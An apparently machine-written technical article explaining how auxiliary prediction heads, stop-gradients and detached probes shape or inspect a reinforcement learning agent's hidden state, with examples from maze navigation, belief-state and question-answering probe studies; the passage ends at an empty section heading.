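# Auxiliary prediction heads for shaping and inspecting a reinforcement learning agent's hidden state

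## How a prediction head is attached to a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or the angles of a robot's joints, and takes an action. It sometimes also receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In the systems described here, a neural network computes the policy by outputting a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the agent collects more reward over time.

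Most of the agent's network is the trunk, which turns observations into a hidden state, a vector of activations. A much smaller policy head turns the hidden state into action probabilities. A recurrent trunk carries its hidden state from one step to the next, so that state also serves as the agent's memory. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, is a large example. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a recurrent block of 4,096 units that holds 84% of the network's parameters, with small output layers on top.

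Whatever the policy takes into account when it picks an action has to be present in the hidden state, but nobody can tell by looking at its 4,096 unlabeled numbers whether they encode, say, who is winning. A prediction head is a second small network that takes the hidden state as input and outputs something other than the next action, such as the agent's position, the winner of the game, or the answer to a question. Researchers add such heads either to find out what the hidden state encodes or to change what it encodes. Which of these a head can do depends on how far back the gradient of its loss flows.

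### The combined loss

An optimiser trains a network by reducing a loss, a number that is lower when the outputs are better. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and the optimiser moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, starting from the output, so a layer receives a gradient only if the calculation reaches it.

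For the policy, the usual tool is the policy gradient, a training method that makes actions which led to more reward more likely. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, give the gradient of expected reward as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\right]$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*, *Q* is the expected future reward after that action, and *V* is the expected future reward from the state, averaged over the policy's actions. The bracket is positive for actions that do better than average, so the update makes them more likely and makes worse-than-average actions less likely.

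A prediction head adds a term. With θ for the parameters of the trunk, ψ for those of the policy head and φ for those of the prediction head, the combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{policy}}(\theta, \psi) + \lambda\, L_{\text{pred}}(\theta, \phi)$$

The weight λ sets how much the prediction loss counts relative to the policy loss. Both losses train the trunk parameters θ. The prediction loss does not depend on the policy head's parameters ψ, so it can affect that head only indirectly, by changing the trunk. The policy loss likewise does not depend on the prediction head's parameters φ.

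Most policy gradient agents already have one prediction head, the value head, which estimates the *V* of the formula above. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) documents that the standard code for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, adds a weighted value loss to the policy loss and updates all parameters with one optimiser. Unlike most of the heads in the later sections, the value head also contributes to the policy gradient through its output. Even if no gradient from the value loss reached the trunk, the value estimates would still help decide which actions the update makes more likely.

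RBC Borealis, in a tutorial on auxiliary tasks, traces the idea of extra loss terms to 1990, when Suddarth and Kergosien gave small neural networks additional outputs to learn, called "hints". In 2011 Sutton and colleagues brought extra predictions into reinforcement learning with Horde, an architecture that learns many general value functions at once. A general value function predicts the sum of a signal over future steps, like an ordinary value function, but the signal need not be reward. It could, for instance, count the moves left in a game. Horde learned each function with its own weights, so the predictions had no shared representation to improve. UNREAL, the agent that Jaderberg and colleagues built in 2016, attached the extra tasks to the trunk that the policy uses. It learned to control how the pixels change in each cell of a grid over the screen, to predict whether the next reward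 would be positive, negative or zero, and to refit its value function on replayed experience. On Labyrinth, a suite of first-person 3D tasks, UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance, against 54% for the same agent without the extra tasks, and learned about ten times faster. Its benefit on Atari games is less clear. Jaderberg and colleagues claim a significant advance over earlier agents, while *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2021) calls the improvement marginal.

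### Four wirings

The combined loss does not specify which parameters each term may change. The designer controls this with a stop-gradient, an operation that passes values forward unchanged but blocks the gradient in the backward pass. There are four possible arrangements, depending on where the designer places the stop-gradient and whether a further term protects the policy.

| Wiring | The policy loss trains | The prediction loss trains |
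|---|---|---|
| Detached head | trunk and policy head | prediction head only |
| Attached head | trunk and policy head | trunk and prediction head |
| Policy loss blocked from the trunk | policy head only | trunk and prediction head |
| Attached head, policy outputs held in place | trunk and policy head | trunk and prediction head, with a penalty on changes in the action probabilities |

A **detached head** has a stop-gradient between the hidden state and the prediction head. The head still receives the hidden state as input, but its loss trains only the head, so it can inspect the hidden state but cannot shape it. It is a probe, a predictor that tests what the hidden state encodes. It is unusual for a probe in that it trains while the agent is still learning, so it has to keep adjusting as the hidden state changes. Success on fresh data shows that this kind of head can decode the information.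 Failure is harder to interpret, since the information may be missing or may be in a form too complicated for a small network to extract.

When a prediction head is attached without a stop-gradient, the trunk receives the sum of the prediction and policy gradients. This can help if features that serve the prediction also serve the policy, but it can hurt if the two gradients point in opposing directions. RBC Borealis describes a precaution from Du and colleagues (2018), which drops the prediction gradient whenever the angle between the two exceeds 90 degrees. For the value head, the benefit of sharing a trunk depends on the environment. ICLR Blog Track found that separate policy and value networks clearly beat a shared trunk in simple control tasks, probably because the two objectives compete.

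An attached head trains only the layers that its input passes through. UNREAL's reward predictor, for example, takes its input from the convolutional layers that process the image and bypasses the recurrent layers, so it shapes how the agent processes images, while only the other losses train its memory. Because nothing else in the agent uses this predictor's output, Jaderberg and colleagues could train it on a sample deliberately skewed so that half the examples contained reward, without biasing the value function or the policy.

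**Policy loss blocked from the trunk.** This design puts the stop-gradient on the policy branch instead, so only the prediction losses shape the hidden state that the policy head uses. Zheng and colleagues used it as a harsher test of their prediction tasks, since the reward no longer helps to train the trunk. The block need not last for the whole of training. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a robot policy built on a video-generation model, lets the action gradient reach that model on a schedule; while the gradient is blocked, the video model keeps learning from its visual loss.

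**Attached head with a penalty on policy change.** In *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020), the prediction loss updates the trunk, but a second term penalises the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the old and new action probabilities. The hidden state can then change a good deal while the policy's choices change little.

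### The effect of a stop-gradient, in numbers

A network with one trunk weight and one head weight is enough to show the difference between a detached and an attached head. Suppose the input is 1 and the trunk weight is 0.5, so the hidden value is 0.5. The head weight is 2, so the head predicts 1. The target is 3, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(1 − 3)² = 2.

Backpropagation starts at the prediction, where the gradient is the error, 1 − 3 = −2. The gradient for the head's weight is the error times the hidden value, −2 × 0.5 = −1. This is the same with or without the stop-gradient, which sits between the trunk and the head. The gradient for the trunk's weight is the error times the head's weight times the input, −2 × 2 × 1 = −4, unless the stop-gradient blocks it, in which case it is 0.

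| | Attached | Detached |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the head weight | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient on the trunk weight | −4 | 0 |
| Head weight after one step (learning rate 0.1) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Trunk weight after one step | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| New prediction (target 3) | 1.89 | 1.05 |
| Probability of the first action | about 71% | about 62% |

The last row adds a policy. Suppose the agent has two actions and uses the hidden value *h* as the logit of the first, so it picks that action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−h)). At *h* = 0.5, this probability is about 62%. The attached head moves *h* to 0.9, which raises the probability to about 71%, even though the calculation uses no reward and the policy head has not changed.

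The detached head learns more slowly here, but given enough steps its weight will reach 6, which produces the target, 6 × 0.5 = 3. Suppose, though, that two situations produce the same hidden state, but the correct prediction is 3 in one and 1 in the other. A head of any size receives the same input in both situations, so it must give the same prediction, and minimizing the average squared error will bring that prediction to 2. Unlike a detached head's loss, an attached head's loss can make the two hidden states different.

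The example also shows that the trunk's gradient grows with the head's weight. This matters in ordinary PPO code, which initializes the value head's weights with a scale of 1 and the policy head's with a scale of 0.01, according to the ICLR Blog Track article. Early in training, an error in the value estimate therefore reaches the trunk through weights about a hundred times larger than the policy head's.

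The jump of nine percentage points in one step is due in large part to the toy numbers. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how the value head's gradient affects pairs of agents that have already learned to cooperate. They used two small games, MinEx, in which agents produce and exchange goods, and CleanUp-lite, in which an agent must give up some harvest to keep a shared resource clean. They continued training from identical starting policies with an attached value head, a detached one, or no learned value head. They also multiplied all training rewards by a constant, which leaves the game's incentives unchanged but changes the value head's targets and therefore the gradient that an attached head sends into the trunk. They counted a run as failed once the agents missed the criteria for cooperation at five checkpoints in a row.

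Cooperation became more fragile as the reward scale rose when the value head was attached, but lasted close to the longest time the experiment could record when it was detached. In the main experiments, no run without a value head failed. The attached and detached arms had the same value head, starting weights and forward computation, so the difference is good evidence that the gradient into the trunk made cooperation fragile. However, the evidence comes from two small games, and under other optimiser settings every arm survived, or agents failed even without a value head.

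### Three senses of "without changing the policy"

The claim that a head works without changing the policy can mean three things, and it can be true of a system in one sense but false in another.

It can mean that no gradient from the head's loss reaches the parameters that compute the policy, including those of the trunk. A detached head meets this condition by construction, and researchers can check it by measuring the gradient, as Hao and colleagues did.

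It can also mean that the network returns the same action probabilities for the same observations, though its parameters may change a great deal. Berner and colleagues enlarged parts of OpenAI Five's network in the middle of training and, where they could, set the outgoing weights of the new units to zero, so that the bigger network computed exactly the same policy as the smaller one. Phasic Policy Gradient uses a KL penalty to keep the policy approximately the same. For a frozen agent, one can check this by comparing the probabilities before and after the head's training. An agent that is still learning from reward changes anyway, so the useful comparison is with a second run that has no prediction head.

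Finally, the claim can mean that the whole system behaves as it would have without the head, which a stop-gradient does not guarantee. One of OpenAI Five's detached heads forecast how each hero would rank within its team in total resources at the end of the game, and a hand-written script used that forecast to decide which heroes bought the team's shared items. No gradient from the head's loss reached the trunk, but a different forecast would have given the heroes different items and so changed the game the policy faced. A head affects behavior more directly in robot policies that take its output as an input.

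### A leak through gradient clipping

Even with a stop-gradient, a prediction head can affect the agent's updates through gradient clipping. Most trainers clip the gradient to prevent rare, huge updates. If the gradient's norm, or length, exceeds a threshold, they scale the whole gradient down to that threshold. Standard PPO code uses a threshold of 0.5 and computes a single norm over the gradients of all policy and value network parameters. PyTorch's usual clipping function, *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_*, also treats the gradients of all the parameters it receives as one long vector. If those parameters include a detached head's, the head's gradient adds to the norm and can cause the agent's gradient to be scaled down further.

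When the trainer clips the joint gradient norm, a detached head can shrink the policy's step even though it sends no gradient to the trunk or the policy head. Suppose the gradient for the trunk and policy head has norm 0.3, the detached head's gradient has norm 2, and the clipping threshold is 0.5. The joint norm is √(0.3² + 2²), or about 2.02, so the trainer multiplies every gradient by about 0.25. This reduces the norm of the policy's gradient from 0.3 to about 0.07, and the policy takes a quarter of its normal step. If the trainer clipped the policy's gradient separately, it would leave it unchanged, since 0.3 is below the threshold.

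Hao and colleagues state the effect as a proposition. For a threshold *G* and a full gradient *g*, clipping multiplies the policy's gradient by

$$\chi = \min\left(1,\; \frac{G}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

and a detached value head changes χ whenever clipping is active. The formula also shows how limited the leak is. Within a single update of plain gradient descent, χ alters the length of the policy's step and leaves its direction alone, so the head's loss cannot use this path to write the predicted quantity into the hidden state. It acts more like an unplanned change of learning rate, strongest when the head's errors are largest. Over many updates that can still lead training to a different policy.

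The weight λ therefore needs some care even for a detached head. Without clipping, λ would affect only how the head learns. In the example above, cutting λ to a tenth reduces the head's norm to 0.2 and the joint norm to 0.36, which restores the policy's step to full size.

An adaptive optimiser dampens the effect. Adam, the usual choice for PPO, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If clipping cuts the gradient to a quarter at every step, the numerator and denominator both fall to a quarter, so the step is almost unchanged, except for parameters with very small gradients, where the small constant Adam adds to the denominator matters. The scaling no longer cancels when clipping cuts the gradient by different factors at different steps. A batch on which the head makes large errors then enters the averages with less weight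 than a batch on which it does well, and the policy learns less from it. The MinEx runs of Hao and colleagues combined Adam with a global norm, so they had this coupling, yet the agents with a detached value head kept cooperating. This suggests that the effect was mild in that game, but it could be larger where the head's loss is bigger or more erratic.

PyTorch's clipping function accepts any set of parameters, so the trainer can fix this by calling it once for the trunk and policy head together and once for the prediction head. In the example, this leaves the policy's gradient norm at 0.3 and reduces the prediction head's from 2 to 0.5. For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues instead limited each parameter's gradient based on that parameter's own past gradients, so a large gradient in one head did not affect the clipping of any other parameter.

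Even with separate clipping, a detached head can affect the policy through other operations that the trainer applies to all gradients jointly. The trainer of *ZERITH V2.5*, for example, stops with an error before applying the update if a loss or the gradient norm is infinite or undefined. Under such a rule, a numerical fault in the head also prevents the policy from being updated.

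## Maze agents with a position decoder

The agent's position is the obvious thing to look for in a maze agent's hidden state. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes agents built at DeepMind with both attached and detached heads. The attached heads predicted depth and whether the agent was revisiting a place, which helped train the trunk. A detached decoder was used to measure how precisely the resulting hidden state encoded the agent's position.

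### Five mazes and three agents

The agents saw an 84 × 84 colour image from inside a 3D maze and chose among eight actions for turning and accelerating. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and sent the agent to a new starting place to find it again. Apples (1 point) and strawberries (2 points) encouraged exploration. Two Static mazes, one of 5 × 10 squares and one of 9 × 15, kept the goal in the same place throughout training. Two Random Goal mazes had similar layouts, but the goal moved at the start of each episode and only then, so an agent did best to explore first, remember where the goal was and go straight back to it. The fifth maze, the I-maze, had a central corridor and four arms, with the goal in an alcove in one of them.

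All the agents learned by A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a policy gradient method in which many copies of the agent play at once and the policy and value heads share a trunk. The simplest agent computed its policy from the current image alone, with no memory. The second added an LSTM, a recurrent layer with learned gates that control what it keeps and discards. The third, called Nav A3C, was the only one with auxiliary heads. It stacked two LSTMs and received its velocity, last action and last reward as well as the image.

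### How the labels for depth and loop closure arise

The depth label came from the simulator, which already computes distances to draw the scene. Mirowski and colleagues cropped and shrank the depth image to 4 × 16 pixels and sorted each pixel into one of eight distance bands, spaced to emphasize distant objects. The head outputs a probability for each band at each of the 64 pixels. A version that predicted distance as a number did worse. When two distances are plausible, squared error pushes such a head towards a value between them, whereas a distribution over bands can assign probability to both.

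Mirowski and colleagues also tried giving the agent depth as an extra input channel. This did worse than predicting depth as a number, and in general worse than predicting it in bands. A depth input adds information but no training signal, so the trunk still has to learn from reward how to use depth, and an agent that has yet to find the goal gets little reward. Predicting depth supplies 64 correct answers on every frame from the start of training, and the gradient builds features of the maze's geometry in layers that the policy also uses. The task is learnable because a single colour image can be enough to estimate depth. The trained agent also needs no depth sensor, since the policy never uses the head's output.

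The second attached head predicted loop closure, a term from robot mapping for returning to a place already visited. To make the label, the researchers added up the agent's velocity over time to get its position *p* at each step. The label is 1 if the agent is within one square of an earlier position and was at least two squares away at some point in between:

$$l_t = 1 \iff \exists\, t' < t'' < t:\ \lVert p_t - p_{t'}\rVert \le 1 \ \text{ and } \ \lVert p_t - p_{t''}\rVert \ge 2$$

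Without the second condition, an agent that stood still would count as having returned. Unlike depth, which depends only on the current frame, loop closure depends on the agent's path, so its loss pushes the trunk to keep a record of that path. In the large Random Goal maze, the head reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. Some of its false alarms came when the agent was a few squares from a real loop closure.

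### Reward and position accuracy

The heads helped the agents earn more reward. Mirowski and colleagues measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns quickly or reaches a high score. In the large Random Goal maze, the area was 37.0 for Nav A3C without heads, 66.0 with a depth head on the image layers, and 82.1 with a depth head on the upper LSTM. The LSTM's head may have helped more because its gradient trains the memory as well as the image layers. Adding loop closure to an agent with both depth heads increased the area in all five mazes, but never by more than 4.5 points. The agent with only the LSTM depth head did better in every maze than the agent with all three heads.

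The agent without heads learned from clipped rewards, which count an apple as much as the goal, because its training was unstable on the full rewards. The depth agents stayed stable on the full rewards, so some of their advantage may come from using a better reward signal. That would still be a benefit of the heads, but a less direct one than better features.

The position decoder was a linear classifier that chose among 50 squares in the small mazes, 135 in the large ones and 77 in the I-maze. If the agent visited all squares equally often, guessing would be right at most 2% of the time. For agents with memory, the decoder's input was the hidden state of the last LSTM. The table gives the mean score of the best agent of each type over 100 test episodes, followed by the decoder's accuracy on that agent.

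| Maze | No memory | One LSTM | Nav A3C, depth (image layers) and loop closure | Nav A3C, depth (LSTM) | Nav A3C, all three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, small | 84; 64.3% | 110; 88.6% | – | 122; 95.4% | 123; 94.5% |
| Static, large | 111; 55.6% | 155; 80.4% | – | 202; 94.0% | 192; 92.6% |
| Random Goal, small | 64; 51.8% | 66; 51.1% | – | 91; 85.5% | 74.6; 83.7% |
| Random Goal, large | 77; 30.0% | 51.3; 33.4% | 106; 51.0% | 109; 72.4% | 102; 81.5% |
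| I-maze | 102; 42.2% | 203; 87.8% | 252; 68.5% | 269; 62.3% | 251; 61.0% |

Mirowski and colleagues observe that position accuracy and score seem to be correlated, which mostly holds in the first three rows. In the large Random Goal maze, however, position could be decoded most accurately from the agent with all three heads, yet that agent scored lower than the one with only the LSTM's depth head.

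The I-maze is a stronger counterexample. The plain LSTM agent scored 203 with a position-decoding accuracy of 87.8%, while the best agent scored 269 with an accuracy of only 62.3%. The likely reason is the maze's symmetry. Opposite arms look almost the same, and the routes to diagonally opposite arms use the same sequence of turns. In a two-dimensional plot of memory activations, the plain LSTM agent had four clusters, one for each goal location. An agent with depth and loop-closure heads had two clusters in the LSTM that determines its policy, each covering a diagonal pair of arms. A policy can use the same routine for both arms of a pair, so it can navigate well without distinguishing them. A decoder that predicts the exact square will then be less accurate on the better agent.

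The table also doesn't show that the attached heads made position more decodable. The agents with heads also had a second LSTM and received their own velocity, from which a recurrent network can work out its position by adding up its movements. The paper gives no position accuracy for Nav A3C without heads, so the effect of the heads can't be separated from the effects of these other changes. The same problem applies to a longer run in the large Random Goal maze, where the plain LSTM agent trained for twice as many frames. Its score rose from 57 to 90 and its position accuracy from 33.4% to about 65% (the paper gives both 64.1% and 66.5%), still short of the 103 and 72.4% that the agent with a depth head on its LSTM had reached in half as many frames. Mirowski and colleagues conclude that the head does more than speed up learning, which may be right, but the extra inputs could explain part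 of the gap.

### Belief states

The decoder outputs a probability for every square. After the agent moved to a new starting place, these probabilities spread out, and they narrowed again as it saw more of the maze. A distribution that behaves like this resembles a belief state, the probability of each possible situation given everything the agent has observed and done:

$$P(x_t = x \mid o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

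Here *x* is a possible state of the environment, such as a position and a direction of view, and the *o*'s and *a*'s are the past observations and actions. The belief state, a list of probabilities over *x*, contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. At best, a recurrent network's hidden state contains the same information in another form, and a decoder trained to classify the position turns it back into probabilities.

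Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, tested whether prediction alone could produce such a hidden state. They collected data with a policy that chose actions at random, and trained a recurrent network to predict observations without any reward. They then used detached decoders to try to recover the agent's position, orientation and past path, and the locations of objects.

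In a small gridworld where the agent could see only a 5 × 5 window, the decoded probabilities at first excluded only the squares that past moves made impossible. When the top wall came into view at step 32, the probabilities narrowed to three neighboring states. About twenty steps later they settled on one state and stayed there for the rest of the episode. A spread-out prediction could also mean that the network has lost information, but a network that had lost information would not keep narrowing the options as evidence arrived.

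### Contrastive prediction, one step and thirty steps ahead

The main loss Guo and colleagues tested is an action-conditional form of contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which trains a network to tell the true future observation from a false one.

1. A recurrent network summarises the observations and actions up to time *t* in a hidden state.
2. A second recurrent network starts from that hidden state and takes in only the next *k* actions, which gives a forwarded state *s*.
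3. A small classifier receives *s* together with an encoded image. In one case this is the image that the agent really saw at time *t* + *k*, written *z*⁺, and in the other it is an image picked at random from the same training batch, *z*⁻.
4. The loss is low when the classifier accepts the true image and rejects the other:

$$-\log \sigma\big(f(s, z^{+})\big) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(f(s, z^{-}))\big)$$

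Here *f* is the classifier's raw output and σ converts it into a probability. The gradient flows back through both recurrent networks, so this head is attached. The older form of CPC omits the actions, which matter because what the agent will see in thirty steps depends on where it goes in the meantime.

The next table gives the position decoder's loss on new episodes (lower is better) after training with different objectives. Frame prediction means predicting the pixels of the next image.

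| Environment | Frame prediction, 1 step | CPC with actions, 1 step | CPC with actions, 30 steps | CPC without actions, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single room, fixed objects | 0.118 | 0.689 | 0.240 | 0.562 |
| Nearly symmetric room | 0.517 | 2.274 | 0.689 | 0.482 |
| Maze | 0.178 | 0.638 | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Hilly terrain | 1.831 | 3.348 | 1.589 | 2.280 |

In the version with actions, extending the prediction from one step to thirty cut the loss by more than half in all four environments. At one step, the next frame looks so much like the present one that the classifier can reject a random image without any information about where the agent is. At thirty steps that resemblance is gone, so position becomes useful. Predicting pixels does not allow the same shortcut, which is probably why one-step frame prediction did so well in the visually simple environments. The version without actions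 did better in the nearly symmetric room, where only faint moving lights on the walls distinguish one side from the other. Guo and colleagues could only speculate about why.

These figures come from two runs per setting. In all four environments the decoder also received the agent's starting position and direction, so the figures measure how well the hidden state tracked movement from a known start, which is easier than locating an agent from scratch. In a separate test with two parallel hallways, the decoder did not receive the starting position and could not tell the hallways apart until the agent was near enough to the exit to look out.

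### SimCore and the top-down map

A map is a harder target than a position because it includes places that are out of sight. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) argue in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* that one-step prediction is poorly suited to learning a map. In a realistic scene, the last few frames almost determine the next one, so a model can predict well without using its longer memory, and little gradient then reaches that memory.

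Their remedy, SimCore, is a recurrent simulation network that starts from the agent's hidden state and runs forward on actions alone, as in action-conditional CPC. After *k* steps an image model has to assign a high probability to the whole frame that the agent saw at that time:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t,\,k} \log p\big(x_{t+k} \mid s_t^{k}\big)$$

Here *x* is the frame and *s* is the simulated state *k* steps after time *t*. The largest *k* is the overshoot length. To save computation, the loss covers only about six starting points in each stretch of experience and two future frames from each. The image model is generative, meaning it represents a range of possible frames. This should matter more at long horizons, where a model that outputs a single frame blurs the possibilities together.

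The cleanest test used Random City, a plane with coloured boxes as buildings, rearranged in each episode. The agent moved between random locations under a scripted policy, so again there was no reinforcement learning. One detached decoder predicted position and orientation, and another produced a top-down map of the city. Buildings appeared in the decoded maps as the agent came across them and stayed there after they left its view.

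Up to a point, longer overshoots made both position and map easier to decode for every loss that Gregor and colleagues tried. The contrastive loss was best for position at all lengths but poor for maps. With an overshoot of one step, the squared error of its decoded maps was about 160, against about 117 for SimCore with an overshoot of twelve and an extra memory module. The researchers suggest that accurate position helps distinguish moments within an episode, while cities vary so much that they can be told apart without a map. Telling cities apart is not enough for a loss that requires reproducing the whole frame.

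The memory comparison suggests that an agent's memory can contain information that a decoder recovers poorly. One memory design stored a vector from every past step, discarding almost nothing, but produced worse maps than a design that compressed the past. Gregor and colleagues think the information was probably present but hard to extract. The choice of decoder can also make a large difference. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) later tested a language model acting in a grid. A small nonlinear network recovered the contents of the grid's cells from the model's activations with about 70% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear one.

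When Gregor and colleagues attached SimCore to agents that were learning from reward, the agents needed substantially less experience, both in DeepMind Lab's mazes and in a world of movable blocks where they built stairs and towers to reach food. Training slowed by 20–40%. Maps became harder to decode, and the decoder's error varied widely during training. The policy gradient may have been overwriting the map, or the hidden state may have changed its format faster than the decoder could follow. On a large terrain, the decoded map lost areas the agent had not seen for a while. Longer overshoots did better than shorter ones in the mazes but brought no extra reward, perhaps because landmarks on the horizon let the agent find the goal without a map.

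### Visible now or remembered

A decoder may recover the agent's position simply because the current frame reveals it. Mirowski and colleagues tested agents without memory, whose hidden state depended only on the present image, and the decoder still located them 64.3% of the time in the small Static maze. In the small Random Goal maze, decoding accuracy was 51.1% for the LSTM agent and 51.8% for the memoryless one. The LSTM agent's figure is about 25 times chance, but it is not evidence that the agent remembered where it was. In the I-maze, accuracy was 42.2% without memory and 87.8% with it, which suggests that the agent did use memory there.

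The decoder can also memorise object positions instead of reading them from the hidden state. Guo and colleagues suspected that this had happened in the room where objects never moved, where positions were easy to predict. In rooms with randomly placed objects, the hidden state contained almost no information about where they were.

They then built a small room with two objects in random places. When touching an object had no effect, the decoder could locate it only while it was in view. When touching one sent the agent back to its starting position, the decoder could still locate the objects after the agent had turned away, and the decoding loss for 30-step CPC with actions was 0.086, compared with 0.164 in the first version. The objects were equally visible in both versions, but remembering them helped to predict later frames only in the second, so the training loss determined what the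 memory kept.

Removing the current frame is the most thorough way to rule it out as the source of an agent's spatial information. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) trained agents to reach a given point while sensing only their own movement. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time in unfamiliar environments and drew on roughly 1,000 steps of past experience. They also built up maps in their memory, which left out exploratory detours and could not have come from images.

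Navigation studies from 2025 and 2026 still use such decoders, and several test for past or hidden information as well as the present position. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), linear decoders recovered the positions of foraging agents 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. Recovering past positions is evidence of memory, but recovering future ones is weaker evidence of planning, because an agent with regular habits is predictable from its current position. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) predicts the layout of a maze from a walking robot's spatial memory. The predicted map fills in wall by wall, whereas the alternative memory methods have difficulty retaining walls from areas visited earlier.

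*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies linear probes to the LSTM of a drone that has to avoid other aircraft. The drone's position scores 0.80–0.86 on the study's decodability measure, and the probes also recover information that is no longer in the current observation. The next action scores highest, at 0.91, as expected, since the policy head computes it from the LSTM's state.

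The same link between state and action complicates a result in *ALER* (2026), which uses T-mazes where the agent sees a cue at the start and must later turn according to it. On a variant with several combined rules, a probe at the junction recovers the initial cue from the hidden state with 0.98 accuracy, long after the cue has disappeared. Accuracy for the correct turn is 0.70, rising to 0.87 for probes fitted and tested only on successful episodes. The rise could come from better memory, or the probe may be decoding the agent's upcoming action, since in a successful episode the correct turn is also the one the agent is about to take.

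## Exploring agents questioned in English

A position decoder outputs only a position. To find out what else a hidden state encodes, researchers can train more decoders or give one decoder more outputs. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trained two probes on each of the 33 hidden layers of a robot policy, and one of the two marked 224 statements about the objects in the scene as true or false. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, instead used a single decoder that also took a question in English as input. The question specifies what to extract, so the same weights can output a colour, a number or the name of an object.

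### The room and the reward

The agents explored an L-shaped 3D room, which they saw through a first-person image of 96 × 72 pixels. Each episode lasted 30 seconds, or 900 steps, and began with a new random arrangement of 2 to 20 objects. The objects came in 10 colours and 50 "shapes", Das and colleagues' term for kinds of object such as chairs, teddies and bathtubs. An agent earned one point the first time it visited each object. Once it had visited them all, every object was worth a point again.

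Earlier work on "embodied question answering" trained agents to move around to answer a question, but here the policy never received one. It learned by an actor-critic method, like the maze agents of Mirowski and colleagues.

Das and colleagues compared three agents, each with a two-layer LSTM of 256 units per layer as its memory. The plain agent had no extra head. The other two each had a head that simulated up to 16 steps ahead, one using the action-conditional contrastive loss of Guo and colleagues and the other using SimCore.

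The question decoder was detached, and it trained while the agent was learning. It works as follows.

1. A small LSTM processes the question word by word, and the sum of its states becomes a question vector *q*.
2. A second LSTM, the same size as the agent's, starts with the agent's hidden state as its own memory.
3. This LSTM runs for 12 steps and receives *q* at each of them.
4. A small feedforward network (MLP) converts the final state into a probability for each word in a vocabulary of 1,000.

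With sg for the stop-gradient and *h* for the agent's hidden state, this is

$$d_0 = \mathrm{sg}(h_t), \qquad d_i = \mathrm{LSTM}(d_{i-1}, q), \qquad P(\text{answer} \mid h_t, q) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(d_{12})\big)$$

The score is the share of episodes in which the most probable word at the last step is the right answer. If the object is out of view by then, the answer has to come from the agent's memory.

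### Good explorers without answers

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs, with a margin of about three points for most figures. The "question only" column comes from an agent given blank images, and the last column comes from an agent trained without the stop-gradient.

| Question | Question only | Plain | Contrastive | SimCore | No stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
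| What shape is the [colour] object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What is the colour of the [shape]? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a [shape]? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many [shape]s are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many [colour] objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Are there as many of one kind as of another? (two types) | 49, 70 | 53, 70 | 50, 70 | 56, 73 | 51, 76 |
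| What is the [colour] object near the [shape]? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What is the colour of the [shape] near the [shape]? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| Overall | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

Guessing at random among the 50 shapes would be right 2% of the time, so the plain and contrastive agents were close to chance on the first question. Yet all the agents that could see learned to explore well and visited every object more than once in an episode, so they had all seen the answers. The contrastive and SimCore agents collected the most reward, and an observer could not have told from their exploration that the decoder could recover the green object's shape from the SimCore agent but not from the contrastive one. Competence at a task is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state contains readable facts about what the agent has seen.

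This is perhaps unsurprising for the plain agent. A teddy and a bathtub earned the same reward, so the agent lost no reward by treating all objects alike, and the policy gradient did little to preserve information about colours and shapes.

The contrastive agent's failure is harder to explain, because its extra loss did improve the hidden state for reconstructing a top-down view of the room. A decoder that Das and colleagues trained for this task had a lower error on the contrastive agent than on the plain one. They also varied how far ahead the agent predicted, how many false images it had to reject, and whether those images came from the same episode or from others, but no variant got the question decoder above chance. As with the decoded city maps of Gregor and colleagues, a likely reason is that telling images apart takes less detail than reproducing them.

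The plain agent's small overall lead over the question-only baseline comes almost entirely from counting questions. The reward may explain this lead. The agent receives its last reward as an input and earns a point per object, so its memory could contain a rough estimate of how many objects are in the room, and a fuller room probably has more blue objects. That would raise the counting scores even if the agent did not remember which objects were blue.

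### Removing the stop-gradient

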